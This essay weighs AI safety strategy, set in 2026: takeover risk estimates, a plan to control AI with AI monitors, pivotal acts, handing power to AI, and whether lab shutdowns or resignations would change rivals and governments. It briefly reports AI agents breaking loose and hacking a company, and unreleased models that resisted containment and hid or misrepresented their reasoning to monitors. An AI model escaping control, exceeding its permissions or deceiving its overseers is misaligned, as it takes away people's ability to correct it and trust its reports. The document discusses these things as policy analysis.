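Estimates of the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan C in *AI 2040* vary widely. Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70 percent, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20 percent. Lifland's figure here is ten points lower than the one in his table, which suggests how rough all the estimates are. None of these six co-authors considers the plan hopeless, but they call it a bad one because they expect the safety teams to be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

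They prefer a treaty because it would allow far more safety work. Lifland estimates that human safety researchers would put in a total of a million years of work under AI 2040's Plan A, compared with 200 in a race at full speed. Safety work would also get 200,000 times as much computing power. A company that uses five weeks of its lead for safety work would presumably be much closer to the race than to the treaty on both measures.

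### What the models of 2026 show

The record of current models doesn't settle whether a lead of months could be enough for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-funded developers in the world, both had agents that took unauthorized actions on the internet this year, despite strong commercial reasons to prevent such incidents. Axios reported in November that leading companies were developing models that some of their own employees considered too powerful ever to release.

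The companies' records also differ. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but finds its models "obviously less prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's. Prosaic misalignment is roughly the ordinary misbehavior of present systems, such as cheating on a task or misleading a user. If CA23 is right, careful training makes some difference, and the fallback's distinction between better and worse companies has some basis. CA23 also grants that if the risk of misalignment were negligible, Anthropic's strategy might be the best available.

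Some researchers have become much more hopeful. The computer scientist David Dalrymple, known as davidad, works on AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. According to an automatic summary of a podcast interview with him, StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening*, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent in 2022 and under 5 percent at the time of recording. He thought training on written principles was working better than expected, and that the newest models showed signs of genuine wisdom where others suspected sophisticated deception. The models he cited, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, came out in 2025, so they aren't the ones that broke loose this year.

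Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants to keep AI under human control by having AIs monitor other AIs. The monitors would have to be aligned and stay ahead of any misaligned systems. In Mowshowitz's account, Barak is fairly optimistic about the methods themselves but expects the plan to fail on the current path, with people quickly losing control. The plan would need a limit on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. This suggests that the weeks at the brink would be worth more if AI progress had been slower beforehand.

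Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's approach is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of the company's methods. If they are well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone". The same applies to the fallback. Good behavior in today's models is encouraging about the problems within reach, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that can outthink its testers, and no such system was involved in the incidents or successes of 2026.

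### How to divide the effort

Two LessWrong users, Seth Herd and cousin_it, had been debating a related question for some time when Alexander's essay appeared. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) asks where people who want to reduce AI risk should put their money and effort. The two exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were willing to publish. They say they convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer in their views, which had not happened in their previous debate.

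Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), from a satirical news site that an AI writes, briefly summarizes their arguments. By this account, cousin_it thinks activism for a slowdown is undervalued and would move some money toward it. cousin_it argues that the companies move faster than the rest of society, and that activists don't need to be engineers, since Ralph Nader helped make cars safer without ever working on car technology. Herd thinks the answer depends on the particular project, and offers a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own estimates.

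The debate is partly about whether some alignment work does harm by hiding evidence of misalignment. If researchers fix the visible problems, there are fewer alarming incidents, and people may be less cautious than they should be. Researchers could instead withhold the fixes until people are frightened, then do the work at the last minute. Barlark quotes a comparison of this approach to playing chicken with the headlights out. The comparison also applies to the fallback, to the extent that it leaves the most important work for the last few weeks.

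According to Barlark, the exchange also suggests that ideally fewer than 5 percent of the alignment staff would quit loudly, and more of the capabilities staff would. Herd worries that if everyone who is frightened leaves, only the optimists will remain. This position falls between Alexander's and SURA's, and has the advantage of addressing how many people should quit instead of what every decent person must do.

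Herd seems right to prioritize finding out whether alignment results on today's systems predict anything about superhuman ones, since current guesses are largely "vibes". If the results do carry over, a few months of safety work with nearly superhuman AIs might achieve a lot. If they don't, the leading company would have much more work left than it thought, and might not find this out until its rival had caught up.

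Slowing rivals down and doing alignment research also make each other more useful. Suppose, crudely, that progress on alignment is the length of the pause multiplied by the amount of research done each month. A company that can pause for two months gains as much from one extra month as from doing 50% more research each month. When the lead is short, slowing rivals even slightly helps alignment researchers a lot.

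### Who would be in charge afterwards

The AI Futures Project points out that even if a careful company gives up its lead at the right moment and builds an aligned superintelligence, a tiny group of people, possibly a single person, would then control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would present them with options for what to do next, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

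CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy ends with such a choice, a gamble on a "pivotal act". The term usually means a single action that ends the danger from everyone else's AI, for instance by disabling every rival project. Such an act could prevent a catastrophe, but no government would have authorized it, and most would regard it as an attack.

A longer lead makes the fallback safer against misaligned AI by allowing more time for alignment research, but it also extends the period in which nobody can check the winner. A rival three weeks behind will soon have a superintelligence of its own, unless the winner uses those three weeks to prevent it. A nine-month lead gives the winner time to make its position permanent.

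Lifland estimates that under AI 2040's Plan C, the world avoids a misaligned takeover 40 percent of the time but gets a great future only 20 percent of the time. So he expects something else to prevent a great future in half of the cases where AI doesn't take over. Concentrated power is an obvious possible cause, though probably not the only one. Under Plan A, where power is spread more widely, that share falls to about two fifths.

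One answer is that this is still the lesser evil, because a world run by the more conscientious executives may be much better than extinction or a world run by Xi Jinping or a reckless competitor. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading companies reason this way. It agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally correct, but won't advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or global dictatorship. It would rather argue for something good and hope that enough people join in.

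The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that the first people to build superintelligence should be trusted. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) contrasts a single superintelligence, built by the most trustworthy people, with a messy world in which nearly everyone has access to powerful AI and many systems keep each other in check. He thinks plural societies have the better historical record, and wants extremely strong evidence from anyone who says AI is different. This is a good argument against relying on one company's virtue, but a weaker one against misalignment. A hundred competing AIs don't protect anyone if they all have the same flaw, and people can only use well-behaved AIs for defense if somebody has learned how to make them.

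Another answer is to have the AI refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models counts an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of humans, including Anthropic and its employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes. If alignment succeeded, Anthropic's executives would have a superintelligence that wouldn't help them take over. But the AI would have to decide what counts as illegitimate, so people who worry about a few humans running the world could end up relying on an AI that runs it instead.

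Critics call the willingness to accept this outcome "handoverism". In November Axios reported that executives at other companies were objecting to a view they attributed to Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei rejected the accusation, and Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also disavowed the idea. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon argued that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organizations end up handing more of themselves over to AI whatever their original goal, because those that do so have been more successful.

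Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that a handover is unwanted, but have nothing better to offer than talk of doing something democratic. Apart from not building superintelligence, he thinks every alternative he knows of is worse or too unstable to last. Even the happy ending of *AI 2040* involves a handover. By 2040 in that scenario, people have entrusted so many institutions and so much equipment to AIs that they could no longer shut everything down. That handover follows ten years of slower development, whereas a company at the end of Alexander's fallback might face the same decision a few weeks after it stopped training, with a competitor about to release its own system.

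## Whether stopping or resigning changes what others do

A company that stops early gives up whatever safety its lead could have provided. Supporters of SURA expect stopping to change what rivals, governments or the public do. No frontier company has yet closed because it feared its own product, so there is no direct evidence of how others would respond. Some indirect evidence comes from resignations, postponed training runs, and competing executives' statements that they want to slow down.

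### What a shutdown would prove

When an executive warns that AI may kill everyone and then releases a stronger model, many people assume the warning is marketing. The main argument for a shutdown is that nobody could call the warning marketing if the company closed. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announced that it was shutting down because its technology might end the human race and nobody knew how to make it safe, politicians would find it hard to keep dismissing extinction as science fiction. Several other companies have said they might slow down if their competitors weren't racing, and the shutdown would leave them with one fewer competitor in the race.

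Economists call an act like this a costly signal, because someone who didn't mean it wouldn't give up so much. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real and near. She believes AI companies would issue grave warnings 90 percent of the time if it were real and 45 percent of the time if it weren't, since warnings make the product sound powerful. By Bayes' rule, a warning doubles the odds and raises her estimate from 5 percent to about 10 percent. She also believes a rich company would close 20 percent of the time if the danger were real but only 2 percent of the time otherwise. A closure would multiply the odds by ten and raise her estimate from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

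These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters which company closes. A start-up that was running out of money might close anyway and talk about extinction to save face. If the senator thinks it would close 20 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent when it isn't, its closure is no more convincing than a warning. A closure by OpenAI or Anthropic would be much harder to explain away. A fully convinced senator would still have to decide what to do about the companies that hadn't closed.

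A company could also stop building stronger models but stay open, spending all its money on safety research and campaigning for a treaty. That would preserve the alignment team at least until the money ran out, and it would still be a very expensive signal. Investors might sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profits, but since its stock market debut in November it has many more shareholders who could object.

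Anthropic warned in June that a lone slowdown could reduce overall safety, The Irish Times reported. Customers and staff would presumably move to the next company, which would then set the pace. The size of this effect depends on which company that is. If Anthropic closed, much of its business would probably go to OpenAI, so the harm would depend on how much less careful OpenAI is.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this prediction, but that doesn't make it wrong. The prediction is mostly about the months just after a halt, while the argument from costly signals is about how governments respond once they have understood the signal. Both are conjecture, and both could be true, since a halt could make AI development less safe for a year and a treaty more likely after that.

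### The answers to Amodei's essay

Amodei's pacing essay of 12 September is the best recent test of whether one company's example changes what its rivals do. He asked the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, whatever other companies did. Altman agreed within hours. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would "do the same". Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right", according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026).

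Altman's promise is the clearest documented case of a rival following Anthropic's lead. But evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, so the practice was fairly easy to copy. Altman also wrote that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, so the essay can't have given OpenAI the idea, though it may have made the idea easier to endorse in public.

A change in speed is harder to find. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, then its best public model, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Altman endorsed a slower pace two weeks later, but by December the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has put off a training run of its own, but there is no public sign that a competitor did the same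 because of the essay.

Later in the autumn, OpenAI adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November. Its chief scientist proposed limits for the whole industry, and Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Anthropic's example may have helped, but OpenAI's own agents had hacked another company in July, so it would have had reason to tighten its rules regardless of what Amodei wrote.

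Rivals have some reason to wonder how long Amodei's newer promise to stop will last, given what happened after earlier statements of this kind. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked every AI company to stop training its largest models for six months. None did, and he launched a competitor of his own that year. Anthropic has removed its written pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

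The American government's first response was hostile. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that Donald Trump said slowing down would hand China an advantage and, two days after the essay, called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position they had just endorsed. This counts against the hope that a president will listen once the heads of the leading companies agree. But those heads had only made statements, and Trump might have found it harder to dismiss a company that actually closed.

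### What resignations have done

Employees have been leaving AI companies over safety for years, and some of the consequences are easy to trace.

| Who left | What followed | Link to the departure |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, from OpenAI, 2020–21 | They founded Anthropic | Direct |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, from OpenAI, April 2024 | OpenAI released former staff from agreements not to criticize it | Direct, through press coverage |
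| Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, from OpenAI, May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the long-term safety team they had led | Direct |
| Safety researchers, from OpenAI and Anthropic, February 2026 | News coverage | Direct |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic, September 2026 | Enormous public attention, and support from two colleagues | Direct |
| Jacob Coxon, as above | Three chief executives called for a slower pace within days | Doubtful |

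The oldest case complicates both sides' arguments. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they distrusted its approach to safety, and they founded Anthropic, which is now a leading AI developer. Alexander can point to Anthropic as a more careful developer that exists because worried people kept building. A supporter of SURA can reply that its founders warned of the danger but didn't stop, and that they added another competitor.

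OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team within days of the departures of May 2024. It had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise. Leike wrote as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The company lost his research, but the field as a whole kept it because he then joined Anthropic to do similar work, a move that SURA's second plank would have ruled out.

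Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than any of these. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it.

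Two current Anthropic employees then backed Coxon up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more worried they are. Nolan thinks this support is what set Coxon's departure apart from earlier ones. Readers could suspect Coxon of holding a grudge because he had just quit, but it was harder to explain why colleagues still on the payroll would admit the same thing.

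Coxon's departure also did very little harm to the fallback, because he had worked on making models more capable. Hubinger's resignation might have made even bigger news, but Anthropic would have lost the head of its alignment science, and the next person to resign would have had one fewer senior colleague inside to confirm their story. SURA's second plank applies equally to both men, but the difference between their cases supports the suggestion from Herd and cousin_it's debate that capabilities staff should quit more readily than alignment staff.

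Mowshowitz writes in a heading of his reply to Alexander that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". If the aim is to get attention, the record supports him, at least for September. In February, several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). Nothing comparable followed, and in June Anthropic filed for its stock market listing.

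A likely reason for the difference is that by September AI agents had broken out and attacked a real company, so the public had a recent example of what Coxon was warning about. If so, much of his resignation's effect depended on that accident, and the same post might have gotten little attention in February. The accident also makes it hard to tell how the resignation affected policy, because after the July hack executives and officials had reasons to worry about AI whether or not anyone quit. And if OpenAI had been discussing a slower pace for weeks, Coxon's post, only days old, didn't start that discussion.

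### What employees have done without leaving

Six weeks before Coxon's post, employees of the leading companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Nolan put the total above 1,300 in September. Amodei signed it, as did Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

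The letter seems to have changed how executives talk. Amodei's essay borrowed the letter's title almost word for word, and Altman repeated the phrase. The letter's effect on what companies do is less certain. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to growing concern, and the letter is her main example of that concern. But the companies paused to investigate the incidents with their agents, and they might well have done so without the letter.

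The letter's signatories asked only for government help in building the tools for a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Schulman hoped that the companies would voluntarily start designing these tools before the government got involved. Seven weeks after the letter appeared, the president rejected the whole idea. The signatories had gained the support of some of their employers, but not yet the government help they had asked for.

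By November some employees wanted much more than the letter had called for. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies and reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources said that those models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely, which is close to SURA's first plank.

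These people reached the public without giving up their jobs, and they knew about models that someone who left in the spring had never seen. But an anonymous source makes no visible sacrifice, so a skeptic can suspect exaggeration, and an employer can ignore an unsigned complaint. Several of the employees Mills interviewed said their executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, which is some evidence against the view that worried people should stay to influence the leadership.

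She also reports a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did this could still use the models to build their successors. The race would then continue with fewer people able to watch it, though it might look like a pause from outside because the public would stop seeing stronger models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

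### Would one country's restraint move another?

SURA's third plank has better precedents than the other two. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States, whatever other countries did. His example helped to produce a treaty banning them, which opened for signature in 1972 and which the Soviet Union signed. But the treaty didn't provide for inspections, and the Soviets violated it by building the largest biological weapons program in history. Nixon had also given up very little, since the United States still had its nuclear weapons.

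Pauses in nuclear testing also had mixed results. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy promised that the United States wouldn't test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Eight weeks later the United States signed a partial test ban with Britain and the Soviet Union, although negotiators had already spent years working on the terms. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted all Soviet tests and invited the Americans to join him. They declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after about a year and a half. Both offers were conditional, like Irving's pause. But other countries could detect the atmospheric tests covered by Kennedy's offer from far away, and they can't detect a training run that way.

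Another argument for restraint doesn't depend on setting an example. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This holds if each government fears losing control of superintelligence more than it wants to have it first. The two countries are then in the same position as the two companies that would both gain from a joint pause but lose by pausing alone.

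That argument supports a treaty rather than stopping regardless of what others do. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust. Martin and Kelly similarly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If they are right, neither country has to stop first. Otherwise, an American halt might still impress China's government, but the US government couldn't tell whether China had also stopped.

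China may also object to the terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. An American halt would let China catch up, which would remove that objection but might also remove its reason to bargain. Nobody knows which effect would matter more.

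*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the two governments can still make the race safer, and that the United States has a security interest in doing so even if it neither trusts China nor slows down.

The talks so far fit that description. AI was one of the subjects when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios reported that after the visit the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine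 Thorbecke wrote in December.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. But two months after calling the case for pacing AI development a conspiracy, Trump was discussing guardrails with Xi, though neither country had stopped any AI development first. This shows that talks can start without a unilateral halt. Whether a halt would have led to better talks is unknown.

### Why public worry hasn't become a pause

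Americans were uneasy about AI well before the September resignations. In the spring, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cited an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. By October, 64 percent of American adults in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that Coxon or the executives changed anyone's mind.

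People who want AI to move more slowly also may not care enough about it to change their vote. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, below jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. A person worried mainly about her job may support a slowdown but be satisfied with money for retraining, which a politician can offer without restricting the training of AI models.

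The industry is also better organized than its opponents. In March, a protest outside Anthropic's office drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By then, according to Transformer, a network of political action committees funded by investors and AI executives had reported raising more than $75 million. The protesters' demands may be part of the problem. Most executives might accept a demand that they promise to pause if everyone else does too, but it is much harder to get people to protest for that than for SURA's demand to stop.

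A protest at Anthropic's stock market debut in November went better. It was well attended and reporters came, though its organizers had only a couple of days to plan it. In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) still thought it was far too friendly to the company. Some signs had jokes only insiders would understand. One speaker ended by shouting "shut it down!" and then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only AI that builds stronger AI. Tadepalli thinks a reporter would have seen a family squabble. The protest was confusing because the protesters liked many of the people at Anthropic and thought well of their motives, which is roughly Alexander's view of the careful companies.

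Some advocates want a broader movement that also addresses jobs, children and data centers. Leicht fears that such a movement would drop its demands about extinction once it had to bargain. He would rather rely on the credibility of experts. Coxon's post gives some support to both views, since he was an expert and the post reached far more people than any of the protests.

The worry has led members of Congress to propose bills, but it has not produced a pause. Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* compares their three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models regardless of what China did, so they go a small part of the way toward SURA's third plank. Amodei has asked Congress to pass three other bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security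 acts. Mowshowitz lists these among the ways to slow or restrain China, so they would protect the American lead rather than give it up.

One of the three regulatory proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this month, those measures would not begin until the middle of 2028. The AI Futures Project's November forecasters all think AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.
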